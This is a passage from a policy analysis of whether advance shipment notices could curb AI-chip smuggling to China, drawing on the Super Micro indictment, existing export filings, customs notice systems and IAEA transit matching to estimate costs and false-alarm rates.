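In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant.

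The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of them went from American assembly plants to the manufacturer's buildings in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they continued to China without a licence.

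Notices for the first two legs would have given the correct sender, recipient and contents, but if the form had asked for the end user, the answer would have been false. An honest notice for the last leg would have revealed the smuggling, so the smugglers would have sent none or described the goods as something else. As in the other two cases, the goods reached the declared buyer before they disappeared, so even a working seal on the crates would not have prevented the smuggling.

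The main benefit of advance notice is the chance to hold a shipment before it leaves, and the manufacturer's compliance staff already had that chance. They did place holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Two of the defendants allegedly tried to get the holds lifted, using a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Company insiders would have found it harder to pressure a government office, which is a reason to send notices outside the firm. But the same false leases might have satisfied an official who only read documents.

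The case also shows how much the timing of a notice can matter. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, about $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. Under the CNAS draft rule, reports on deliveries in those weeks would have been due on 31 May or 30 June, after the servers had gone. With two weeks' warning, an inspector could have been in Company-1's warehouse before the repacking.

Over the whole scheme, though, a late report would have mattered much less. Purchases of $2.5 billion over two years average roughly $100 million a month. If officials had acted promptly on the first suspicious report, a two-month delay in reporting would have let through about $200 million, less than a tenth of the total. This assumes steady purchases. The scheme apparently grew over time, which would make acting on the first reports even more valuable.

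The Commerce Department inspection described in the indictment came only in December 2025. To prepare for it, Sun and another broker allegedly set out non-working replicas of the servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them. Checking the stickers against a list would therefore not have shown whether the real servers were there, but switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas.

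People prepared to do this are unlikely to be afraid of lying on a notice form. The indictment also accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce officer in person. A notice duty might have more effect on suppliers who would rather not know where their chips go. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law encourages this, because an exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations. A supplier that had to name the recipient and the site before every delivery would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

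### How many chips smugglers move

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. This is the median of a model that extrapolates from press reports, and the model's results range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 chips, so their central estimate rose elevenfold as reports came in.

The model simulates two routes many times, drawing each input at random from a range. On one, sellers in China obtain chips through shell companies abroad. The researchers assume 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. On the other, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The researchers give a 75% chance that only the shell-company route was in use and a 20% chance that both were. The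 remaining 5% or so allows for the whole framework being wrong.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the number of chips each shell company sells, which varies almost sixtyfold across its range, while the number of sellers varies only fourfold. As a rough check, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips per seller a month, which gives 117,000 chips a year, not far from the published median.

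That second range is also weaker. Grunewald and Fist collected press reports that suggest an average of around 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of the range in their model. If all 75 sellers moved 200 chips a year, the total would be 15,000. The researchers set the range higher because single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips are known, and because large professional smugglers may have avoided press coverage. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean most of the 140,000 chips come from sellers whose volumes nobody has observed.

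Their search of three Chinese online marketplaces offers some support. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake.

The American indictment came later and provides a better check. The Malaysian order comes to $50,000 per chip, including the server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, or 25,000 a year for a single customer. Newer chips cost more, and prosecutors quantified diversion for only $510 million of the hardware, or about 10,000 chips. Even so, the case makes the model's high-volume sellers look more realistic and the bottom of its range less likely.

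The number of suspicious sales matters more to people reading the notices than the number of chips. In eight-chip servers, 140,000 chips fill 17,500 machines. At the Singapore average of 22 servers per transaction, that is about 800 sales a year among tens of thousands of notices or more. Most of these sales would look on paper like ordinary deliveries to a cloud company in Southeast Asia.

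## What filing the notices would cost

Exporters of AI chips already tell governments a good deal about their shipments, some of it before the goods leave. Premise 2, that a notice for each shipment would cost too much, therefore concerns the cost of one more filing.

### What American exporters already file

The United States controls exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", which relates computing speed to chip area, is at least 5.92. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, far above the 4,800 threshold.

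Anyone who ships such goods out of the United States normally has to file an export declaration first, through the government's Automated Export System. The Foreign Trade Regulations require the declaration two hours before scheduled departure for air freight, 24 hours before loading for sea freight, and one hour before the truck reaches the border for road freight. Most goods worth $2,500 or less are exempt unless they need a licence.

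The declaration lists the exporter, the final recipient, the country of destination, the carrier, the port, and the description, quantity, weight and value of the goods. For a controlled chip, the exporter adds the control classification and the licence or exception that permits the export. American exporters of AI chips therefore already send an advance notice for nearly every shipment. The Commerce Department estimates that each declaration takes 3 minutes, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026).

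This declaration is much weaker than a treaty notice. Two hours is long enough for a computer to compare names with a blacklist, but not for an inspector to reach a warehouse in Singapore. Only the sender files, so there is no second record to check the declaration against. The declaration covers only goods that leave the United States, so it misses the many chips that go straight from Taiwan to the buyer's country. In the Super Micro case, the sender should have filed declarations for the servers that went from American assembly plants to Taiwan, but the later legs to Southeast Asia and China would not have required them.

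Other American reports are due after the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification* sets out the rules as they stood in December 2025. Companies that export high-performance computers to certain countries must report each export by the end of the following month. The report must still be sent by courier, and it gives the end user's name and address, the carrier, the air waybill number, and the model and serial number of every machine. These exporters evidently have most of the facts that a chip notice would need on file.

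Chip factories also file quarterly reports that list the names and quantities of the controlled chips they make for some designers. They may leave out designers on the department's approved list, so in practice the reports cover lesser-known designers, whose identity is more often in doubt.

For conventional arms, the department takes the data it needs for international reports directly from export declarations, and exporters file nothing extra. A chip notice could work the same way if exporters filed the declaration earlier and completed a few more fields. They would then spend a few extra minutes on each shipment, in addition to the burden of meeting the earlier deadline.

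### The 2023 exception that required notice

The United States has already tried advance notice for some advanced chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A licence exception lets a company export a controlled item without a licence under certain conditions. NAC covered weaker data-centre chips and powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the fastest gaming processors.

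An exporter had to notify the department at least 25 days before shipping to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The department used that time to decide whether the exporter needed a licence after all. Because exporters had to wait for an answer, NAC falls between a notice and a licence. In April 2024 the department moved most other destinations into a separate exception that required no notice.

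The department currently estimates that a licence-exception filing takes 5 minutes, according to the Federal Register. That estimate is an average for all kinds of goods and covers filling in the form, not finding out who the buyer is. In November 2026 the department removed several licence exceptions that belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. NAC is older than that rule, so the repeal alone would not have ended NAC.

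NAC is some evidence that chip companies can file notices weeks ahead. But it covered a narrow range of products and destinations, and the companies that used it had a strong reason to cooperate, because their alternative was to apply for a licence that the department would probably refuse.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its licensing policy for exports of some chips to China. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The department used to review applications with a "presumption of denial", but now decides them case by case if the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

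The exporter must state how many of the chips it has sold to American customers and show that sales to China will not delay American orders. The total computing power it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers. It must list any remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that have parent companies there.

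Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips match the application. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing, but it must do so in the United States, and the exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to the department before export. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC packages most of these chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai would presumably have to cross the Pacific twice.

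This is a far heavier burden than a notice, and the official estimates barely account for it. The department puts a licence application at 29.7 minutes, with or without all these certifications. It expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work, but 100 applications at 29.7 minutes each would take 49.5 hours. The department called the extra work of reporting laboratory results "minimal" and gave no estimate for the testing. The same 29.7 minutes appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule on a different subject. It is safest to treat these estimates as the time needed to fill in a form when all the answers are at hand.

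The rule shows that the American government is willing to impose a check on every shipment of a commercial AI chip. It is weaker evidence that companies would accept one on ordinary sales to allies, because sellers to China had to choose between costly sales and almost none.

### The November 2026 rule

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips there without one if the seller meets reporting requirements.

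The licence requirement also applies to sales within these countries, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Resales like those alleged in the Aperia case would now need American permission unless the buyer qualified as American.

The rule also covers remote use. In 2009 the department took the view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence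 Technology* (2026), says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

For the sales that these rules cover, the seller identifies the buyer, the site and often the buyer's owners before anything ships. The licence does not give the date of each delivery, since one licence can cover many shipments over several years. A notice would add the date and the quantity, and could refer to the licence for the rest.

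| American filing | When it is due | Official time per filing |
|---|---|---|
| Export declaration | Hours before departure | 3 minutes |
| Licence-exception filing | 25 days before shipping, for NAC | 5 minutes |
| Licence application | Before export | 29.7 minutes |
| Report on high-performance computers | End of the month after export | – |
| Chip factory's report | 30 days after the quarter ends | – |

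For a sale from Taiwan to Japan, by contrast, the seller may have filed only customs papers, so a notice would be closer to a new burden.

### Systems that take notices in bulk

Several governments require advance notice of shipments in trades much larger than the AI chip trade, and their experience shows how many notices electronic filing can handle.

India has the largest of these systems. Under its goods and services tax rules, a business that moves goods worth more than 50,000 rupees (roughly $550) generally needs an electronic document called an e-way bill before the truck leaves. The bill lists the supplier, the recipient, the goods, their value and the vehicle number, and it expires after a time that depends on the distance. Businesses generated more than 100 million e-way bills a month in 2025. At that rate, the system handles 42,000 bills, the top of the earlier estimate of chip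 notices for large lots, in less than 20 minutes.

The Indian portal failed under the load on its first day, 1 February 2018, and the government postponed the requirement for interstate trade until April. The system shows that millions of businesses, many of them small, can file before dispatch, but not that their filings are true. Fraud has persisted because a fictitious company can obtain an e-way bill for goods that do not exist. India also has a means of enforcement that an international chip rule would lack, since police and tax officers can stop a truck on an Indian road and detain goods that have no bill.

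The European Union's Import Control System 2 is closer to the chip trade because it covers international air freight. Carriers and freight companies submit data on the sender, the recipient and the goods before cargo is loaded onto an aircraft bound for the EU. Customs officers check the data for security threats such as bombs, and can order the companies not to load the cargo. A fuller declaration is due four hours before arrival on long flights. For sea containers, the declaration is due 24 hours before loading.

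The EU introduced the system in stages between 2021 and 2025, starting with post and express parcels. Vague descriptions such as "electronics" or "parts" are a recurring problem, and the European Commission has put them on a list of unacceptable terms. The system shows that authorities can screen cargo for bombs and answer within hours without stopping air freight. But a few hours would not help them much in working out whether a cloud company in Malaysia is a front.

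The EU's Excise Movement and Control System is the closest match to the chemical treaty's rule, because the sender and the recipient both report. It covers alcohol, tobacco and fuel on which duty has not yet been paid. The sender submits an electronic document before dispatch, and a computer checks it and issues a reference code, without which the goods may not leave. The recipient has five working days after delivery to confirm what arrived. The sender can change the destination while the goods are in transit, as is often necessary in ordinary freight.

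Smugglers evaded this system too. British tax officials have described "mirror loads", in which a gang uses one valid document to cover several truckloads during the time allowed for a single journey. A chip notice that gave only a quantity and a two-week delivery window would have the same weakness, but listing serial numbers would make the trick harder. The excise system also requires the sender to provide a guarantee for the duty, and the sender generally remains liable until the recipient confirms delivery. A seller of AI chips has no such sum at stake when a buyer fails to confirm.

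The EU has required a unique code on every cigarette pack since 2019, and companies report each movement up to the last stop before the shop. A code on the carton stands for the packs inside, and a code on the pallet stands for the cartons. Companies can therefore report a whole pallet with one scan and don't have to scan billions of packs one at a time. A rack of 72 chips could likewise have one code that stands for all the chips in it. The system's main limit is that illegal factories put no valid codes on their packs and send no reports.

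Each of the four systems relies on the tax or customs law of one country or union of countries, and officials can enforce its penalties at the roadside, the warehouse or the port. PEN Online, the drug precursor system, is better evidence that governments without a shared customs authority can exchange notices, though it handles far fewer notices.

### The cost of the paperwork

Suppose chip companies file 40,000 notices a year, near the top of the range for shipments in lots of 10 to 20 racks. If each notice takes a compliance officer an hour, at $100 an hour, filing costs $4 million a year. An hour is 20 times the official time estimate for an export declaration and about twice the estimate for a licence application. If recipients must file too, the total is $8 million a year.

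At $3 million each, the 139,000 racks in the earlier estimate would be worth about $417 billion. Some of the hardware would be cheaper, but the total is surely in the hundreds of billions. The paperwork would cost about $29 per rack, or a thousandth of one percent of its price.

| Assumption | Reports per year | Time each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lots, at the official time for an export declaration | 40,000 | 3 minutes | $200,000 |
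| Large lots, at the official time for a licence application | 40,000 | 29.7 minutes | $2 million |
| Large lots, at one hour | 40,000 | 1 hour | $4 million |
| Every chip in a single eight-chip server | 3.75 million | 1 hour | $375 million |
| One report for every chip | 30 million | 1 hour | $3 billion |

All the rows assume three notifiable legs. The fourth row shows the worst case from the earlier estimates, in which no chips travel in racks and every server travels alone. Three notices would then cost $300 per server. In the Malaysian smuggling case, the buyer paid about $50,000 per chip, or $400,000 for the eight in a server, so the notices would add less than 0.1% to the price.

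The last row assumes that a rule treats each chip as a separate shipment. Filing would then take 30 million hours, the yearly work of about 15,000 people, and cost $3 billion, about 0.7% of the value of the hardware. That cost is substantial, but no sensible rule would require a separate filing for each chip. For a consignment of 20 racks, which contains 1,440 chips, the sender can attach one file of serial numbers instead of filling in 1,440 forms. The makers already print those numbers, and exporters of high-performance computers already report them.

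The $100 rate and the one-hour estimate are assumptions, but the result does not depend much on either. The paperwork for large lots would have to cost a thousand times more to reach 1% of the hardware's price.

### The cost of waiting

Delay could cost far more than paperwork. A rack sitting in a warehouse still has to be financed, and it loses value as newer models appear. If the owner borrows at 10% a year and the rack has a useful life of four years, a $3 million rack costs about $2,900 for each day it sits idle, or about $120 an hour, so even an hour's delay would cost more than filing the notice.

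| Extra days before the rack starts work | Cost per rack | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5,800 | 0.2% |
| 14 | $40,000 | 1.3% |
| 25 (as under NAC) | $72,000 | 2.4% |
| 45 (as for American exporters of Schedule 1 chemicals) | $129,000 | 4.3% |

If every rack waited an extra 14 days, the yearly cost would be about $5.6 billion, or 1,400 times the cost of the paperwork. If each rack traveled in three legs, with a separate wait for each leg, the cost would triple. Such a rule would come close to proving premise 2.

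A notice period delays a shipment only if the goods are finished before the period ends. Large buyers order months ahead, and the factory needs time to build and test the racks. If the seller sends the notice during that time, the period can run out before the goods are ready. The nuclear rule works this way. A seller could also file notices for all three legs at once when it knows the final buyer.

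The waiting cost therefore falls mainly on sales from stock and on orders whose buyer or site is unsettled until the last moment. If a tenth of all racks waited the full 14 days, the cost would be about $560 million a year, or 0.13% of the hardware's value. The number of such sales is unknown, and it affects the total cost more than anything on the form. Exempting late sales to new buyers would save money, but the rule would lose much of its value because these sales are among those an inspector would most want to see.

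### Late changes, small sellers and mistakes

Freight plans change for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled flight, a rack that fails its final test, or a new data centre whose electricity supply is not ready. If the average notice needed three corrections of 20 minutes each, the cost of the paperwork would double to $8 million, which is still very little. Corrections would be expensive if each one restarted the notice period. A rule could avoid this by restarting the period only when the recipient, the delivery site or the quantity changes, and by letting the sender update the flight number at any time.

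Governments already make allowances for goods in transit when they change export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, shipments already on their way to a port on 15 May 2025 could have continued under the old terms if they arrived by 16 June. The November 2026 rule has a similar 30-day clause for some shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. These clauses cover changes in the law, but regulators could write similar ones for shipments that have to be rerouted.

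Small resellers would pay more in proportion to their sales. NVIDIA or Dell can connect a notice system to the software that already produces its invoices. A reseller that spends $10,000 on training and software and sells ten servers in the first year adds $1,000 to the cost of each. For a dealer selling used cards at $5,000 each, an hour of paperwork per card would cost about $100, or 2% of the price, which may be much of the profit.

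Regulators could reduce the burden on small resellers. American licence applications must normally be filed online, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* allows paper applications from anyone who has made no more than one submission in the past year or has no internet access. For a small chip reseller, a free web form would be better than a courier. Exempting small resellers would remove the cost entirely, but smuggling seems to run through resellers more than through large cloud companies.

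Companies may worry more about liability for errors than about the time it takes to file. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction for export-control violations. If a false chip notice counted as a violation, the maximum fine for a consignment of 20 racks would be about $120 million. A careful company would have a lawyer read each notice before filing it. Five hours of legal work per notice at $500 an hour would bring the yearly bill to about $100 million, which is 25 times the basic estimate but only about 0.02% of the value of the hardware.

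Heavy penalties for honest mistakes would make companies file late, after confirming every detail, or fill the form with qualifications. It would make sense to punish false statements about the recipient severely and to let companies correct dates and weights without penalty.

### Industry's objections

No government has proposed a general rule on shipment notices in detail, so chip companies have not had to respond to one. The closest evidence of how they would respond is their objections to American licensing rules. The largest dispute was over the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for many buyers. The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster.

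Ned Finkle, NVIDIA's vice president for government affairs, called the diffusion rule a "regulatory morass" in January 2025. He complained that it was long and would control technology already common in gaming computers. The point about gaming computers is a reasonable objection to any chip rule that covers gaming cards, but the complaint about complexity applies less to notices. The diffusion rule sorted buyers by country, ownership, quantity and security standards, whereas a notice would contain a few facts that the seller needs for the invoice anyway.

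Companies have a better argument when they complain that the rules keep changing. The department did not formally repeal the diffusion rule until November 2026, and in the meantime, as Morrison Foerster notes, it was unclear which parts still mattered. In May 2026 the official regulations still explained how to tell whether an AI model fell under a control that the rule had created. A separate rule extends export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The department suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026, and published a two-month extension of the suspension only on that day, so exporters had to prepare for the suspension either to end or to continue.

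Under a notice system too, companies would pay repeatedly for new software and legal advice if the definition of a notifiable chip changed every few months. Those costs could easily exceed $4 million a year. The department has sometimes given companies time to adjust. Exporters would have had four months to comply with most of the diffusion rule. But the November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, although data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

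Companies sometimes want procedures to follow. The department added due-diligence steps for chip factories in January 2025 "in response to requests from the public", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory that followed a defined procedure can show it acted properly if its customer turns out to be a front. Some sellers of AI servers might value a notice for the same reason, particularly if an authority's failure to object counted in their favour.

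Another objection is that burdens on American chips push foreign buyers towards Chinese ones. This is a serious argument against refusing licences, because a buyer who cannot get an NVIDIA chip has to look elsewhere, but it is much weaker against a form that costs $29 per rack. A buyer would still have reason to switch suppliers if the notice delayed delivery by weeks, or if the buyer did not want any government to know about the purchase.

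## Whether anyone can read and match the notices

Filing 40,000 notices a year would cost the chip industry very little, but premise 3 is that nobody could use them. Officials would have to match senders' reports with recipients' reports and choose which shipments to investigate. The best evidence on matching comes from the IAEA, which matches reports for hundreds of thousands of nuclear transfers a year.

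### How matching works

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 20 racks to a data centre in Malaysia.

1. The maker sends a notice with both companies' names, its order number, the quantity and the planned date.
2. The buyer sends its own notice of the same delivery.
3. Software searches for pairs of notices that could describe one transfer, such as those with the same two companies and the same product.
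4. The software compares the quantities and dates in each pair and allows for small differences.
5. If the details agree closely enough, the software records a match. Otherwise an official has to find out what went wrong, usually by writing to one or both sides.

Step 4 can produce a score instead of a plain yes or no. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for nuclear transfers that scores each pair of reports. Two reports become a candidate pair only if they agree on the batch name, the element and the sites involved. The pair starts with a score of 1 and loses points for differences in mass, date and number of items. If the score falls below a chosen level, the system records a partial match, and an official can see which detail differed. The team tested the prototype only on invented data, so the results do not show how many real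 transfers it would match. The designers initially allowed 60 days between shipping and receipt, which would be far too long for chips, because a smuggler can fly them onward within days.

Matching can help stop a shipment only if both notices arrive before it leaves. The chemical rule ensures this, but under the nuclear rule the importer's notice may arrive after the goods have left. A chip rule that relied on early matching would have to follow the chemical rule on this point.

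### Why the IAEA's software misses most foreign transfers

Matching advance notices is much like the IAEA's task of matching the accounting reports that states file after a shipment. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between countries. The agency's software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones, and people had to handle the rest.

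The study does not give the number of foreign transfers. If they made up a tenth of the total, they would cause most of the manual work, because the software would leave 37,500 foreign transfers and 22,500 domestic ones unmatched. Domestic reports presumably match better because the same national authority handles both reports on a transfer and can correct them before the IAEA sees them.

The Oak Ridge study and the IAEA's 2016 guide for national authorities describe most of the causes in the left-hand column below. The chip examples are hypothetical.

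| Problem with nuclear reports | Likely equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| The recipient gives the batch a new name | The seller uses its order number and the buyer uses its own purchase number |
| The recipient combines two deliveries into one batch | The buyer reports three part-deliveries as one order |
| The two sides report different weights | One side counts chip packages and the other counts pieces of silicon |
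| The two sides report different dates | The seller gives the dispatch date and the buyer gives the installation date |
| The sender uses the code of a site that has closed | The sender gives the address of the buyer's old warehouse |
| One state considers the material reportable and the other does not | The two states have different lists of controlled chips |
| Only one side reports | The buyer's country has not joined the system |
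| The ship breaks down and returns to port | The airline cancels the flight after both sides have filed |

States with nuclear weapons report their nuclear trade voluntarily, so often only one side reports a transfer that involves them. The shipper may report a transfer that the receiver leaves out, and software then has no second report to match. The Oak Ridge team gave officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, an exercise in which a ship returned without delivering its material. If the exporter has already reported such a shipment, the records show material that left one country and never reached another, as they would if it had been diverted.

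Oak Ridge began this work in 2013, when nobody had studied the subject extensively since 1984. In a summary for an IAEA symposium in 2014, Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker listed the effort and timeliness of matching among the challenges. The 2016 study concluded that inaccurate reports delayed the IAEA more than late ones did. This is encouraging for a chip rule because a well-designed electronic form can prevent many errors.

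Most of the remedies the study recommends are simple. Recipients should repeat the shipper's batch name and weights, then correct them if their own measurements differ. Each state should use one set of codes, check reports before sending them, and have a permanent email address for questions about matching. The IAEA should explain more precisely why a report failed to match, and could publish the number of unmatched transfers for each country. The study also suggests that trading partners agree to notify each other before shipments and confirm receipt. Advance notice could therefore make later reports easier to match, a benefit missing from the usual arguments about warning time.

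The IAEA also limits its workload by not pursuing very small discrepancies. For example, it does not ask states about unmatched transfers of 16 grams of plutonium or less, although both states must still report them. The threshold for advance notice is one kilogram of plutonium, more than 60 times as much, so the agency checks much smaller transfers afterwards than states must announce beforehand.

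The 25% figure is at least ten years old. Frazar and colleagues repeated it in 2019 from a 2017 study. The IAEA finished modernising its safeguards computer systems in 2018, so its software may do better now. The figure is best used as a warning of how badly matching can go when many countries file differently.

### Why serial numbers would help

Nuclear material is hard to match partly because it has no fixed identity. Plants blend it, divide it and turn it from gas into powder, and each measurement has some error. In its report on 2019, the IAEA (2020) found signs of biased measurements, poor measurements or poor accounting in 21 of the areas for which plants keep separate accounts.

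Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, proposed that software also use the number on the container, such as a uranium cylinder. That number stays the same when a recipient renames the batch, so using it would let software match more transfers. The IAEA did not require states to report it.

Chips have an even better identifier because each one has its own serial number. If the seller lists 1,440 serial numbers and the buyer lists 1,438, software can identify the two missing chips, even if the buyer combines two deliveries or uses a different order number. With serial numbers, foreign chip transfers could plausibly match at about the 95% rate of domestic nuclear transfers, though nobody has tested this.

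Matching the notices could be difficult because chips go into boards, boards into servers and servers into racks, and each level can have its own identifying number. Nobody can match a list of chip numbers to a list of server numbers unless the assembler supplies a table that links them. Repairs change the contents of a server, so the table also needs updating.

Timing is a harder problem. The easiest time to file a notice is while the factory is still building the racks, but the seller may not yet know which chips will go into them. The early notice would then list only names, quantities and dates. The serial numbers would follow at dispatch, so officials couldn't make the more reliable match until the goods were leaving.

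A match also doesn't prove that the boxes held what the seller listed, because a buyer can copy the list without opening them. The Oak Ridge advice to repeat the shipper's figures has the same weakness, although the study also tells recipients to check the goods. Matching also wouldn't detect swapped labels like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

### How many people matching would need

Suppose senders file 40,000 notices a year, recipients file one for each transfer, and an official needs half an hour for every pair the software cannot match. The table also shows the work for a million transfers, which would be possible if a large share of chips travelled in single servers and the rule had no threshold.

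| Transfers per year | Matched by software | Left for people | Hours of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 25% | 30,000 | 15,000 | 7.5 |
| 40,000 | 95% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 25% | 750,000 | 375,000 | 188 |
| 1 million | 95% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.5 |

At 40,000 transfers, about eight people could do the work even if the software performed as badly as the IAEA's did on foreign transfers. At a million, the quality of the software would determine whether the work needed a small office or a large one.

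Resolving an unmatched pair may take more than half an hour when the answer has to come from abroad. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. Confirming that these exports arrive requires several American agencies, nuclear companies, the IAEA and foreign partners to work together, according to *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018). If each unmatched pair took five hours, 40,000 transfers at the 25% rate would need 75 people.

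Advance notices also have to be read before the chips ship, whereas after-the-fact accounts mostly have no deadline. A team with just enough staff for an average week falls a week behind if notices double for one week. If companies file two weeks ahead, that backlog uses up half the warning time. The receiving body would need spare staff or a rule for choosing which notices to read first.

### Why most alarms would be false

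Matching reveals disagreements between two reports, but smugglers can make their reports agree. In the Singapore case, for example, the notices would have matched. Honest companies would cause most of the mismatches through clerical errors. If software fails to match three-quarters of honest transfers, officials can learn almost nothing about smuggling from a mismatch.

Officials would therefore have to look for other signs, such as a buyer with no history or an order too large for the buyer's electricity supply. Suppose 40 of the 40,000 shipments will be diverted. A screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest shipments would be quite good, but it would flag 36 diversions and 1,998 honest shipments, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

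This happens because honest shipments outnumber diversions by 999 to 1. The result depends heavily on how common smuggling is. The same screen would be far more useful if there were about 800 suspicious sales a year, the figure calculated earlier from Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of smuggling.

| Notices | Diversions | Diversions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
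| 40,000 | 40 | 36 | 1,998 | 1.8% |
| 40,000 | 800 | 720 | 1,960 | 27% |
| 1 million | 40 | 36 | 49,998 | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 800 | 720 | 49,960 | 1.4% |

The table overstates the problem because it counts every notice as a separate case. Most of the warning signs concern the buyer, and officials need to clear an honest buyer only once. If the 40,000 notices came from 2,000 buyers, a screen that wrongly flagged 5% of buyers would raise about 100 false alarms. The number of buyers is an assumption, but large cloud companies would surely account for many notices each. A smuggler who buys repeatedly also gives officials several chances to catch a shipment, and catching one exposes the others. Smugglers could set up a new company for each order, but a new company placing a large order is itself a warning sign.

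A second check would also remove many false alarms. If officials telephoned the data centre and looked up the buyer's accounts, they might clear 90% of the 1,998 honest shipments and keep 90% of the 36 diversions. That would leave about 32 diversions and 200 false alarms, so roughly one in seven of the remaining shipments would be a real diversion. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, because a forged lease that passed the first check would also pass a second one that relied on the same lease.

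### What AI could change

AI could do much of the routine work. The IAEA already uses it to sort public information and review surveillance footage, and expects it to make analysing states' nuclear accounts more efficient. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of a workshop with outside experts, concludes that people still have to validate the results and that AI cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. It also concludes that small, specialised models are often more reliable than general ones.

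Language models have improved greatly since the workshop in January 2025 and can now easily match differently worded forms that describe the same delivery. If software proposed an explanation for each mismatch and an official needed five minutes to approve it, the 30,000 unmatched transfers would take officials 2,500 hours instead of 15,000. The 750,000 in the worst case would need about 31 people instead of 188.

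Finding smugglers is harder, partly because a model would have few confirmed cases to learn from. The IAEA's information division has faced a related shortage of usable data. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) reports that it uses AI models to produce realistic simulated accounts, which outside researchers use to develop statistical methods and the agency uses to train staff. A chip authority could do the same with invented smuggling schemes, but a model trained on them might learn to find only the schemes its designers had imagined.

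AI could also search company registers and procurement records in many languages, which would add new evidence and reduce false alarms. But smugglers can use the same tools to write convincing websites, leases and correspondence. Using AI to review documents alone cannot establish whether the servers are in the building.

Frazar and colleagues built their prototype on a blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot secretly alter. They found that ordinary software could match reports as they arrive and grade each match, two of the three benefits they identified. Only the third, the tamper-proof record, needed the blockchain.

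### The bodies that would receive the notices

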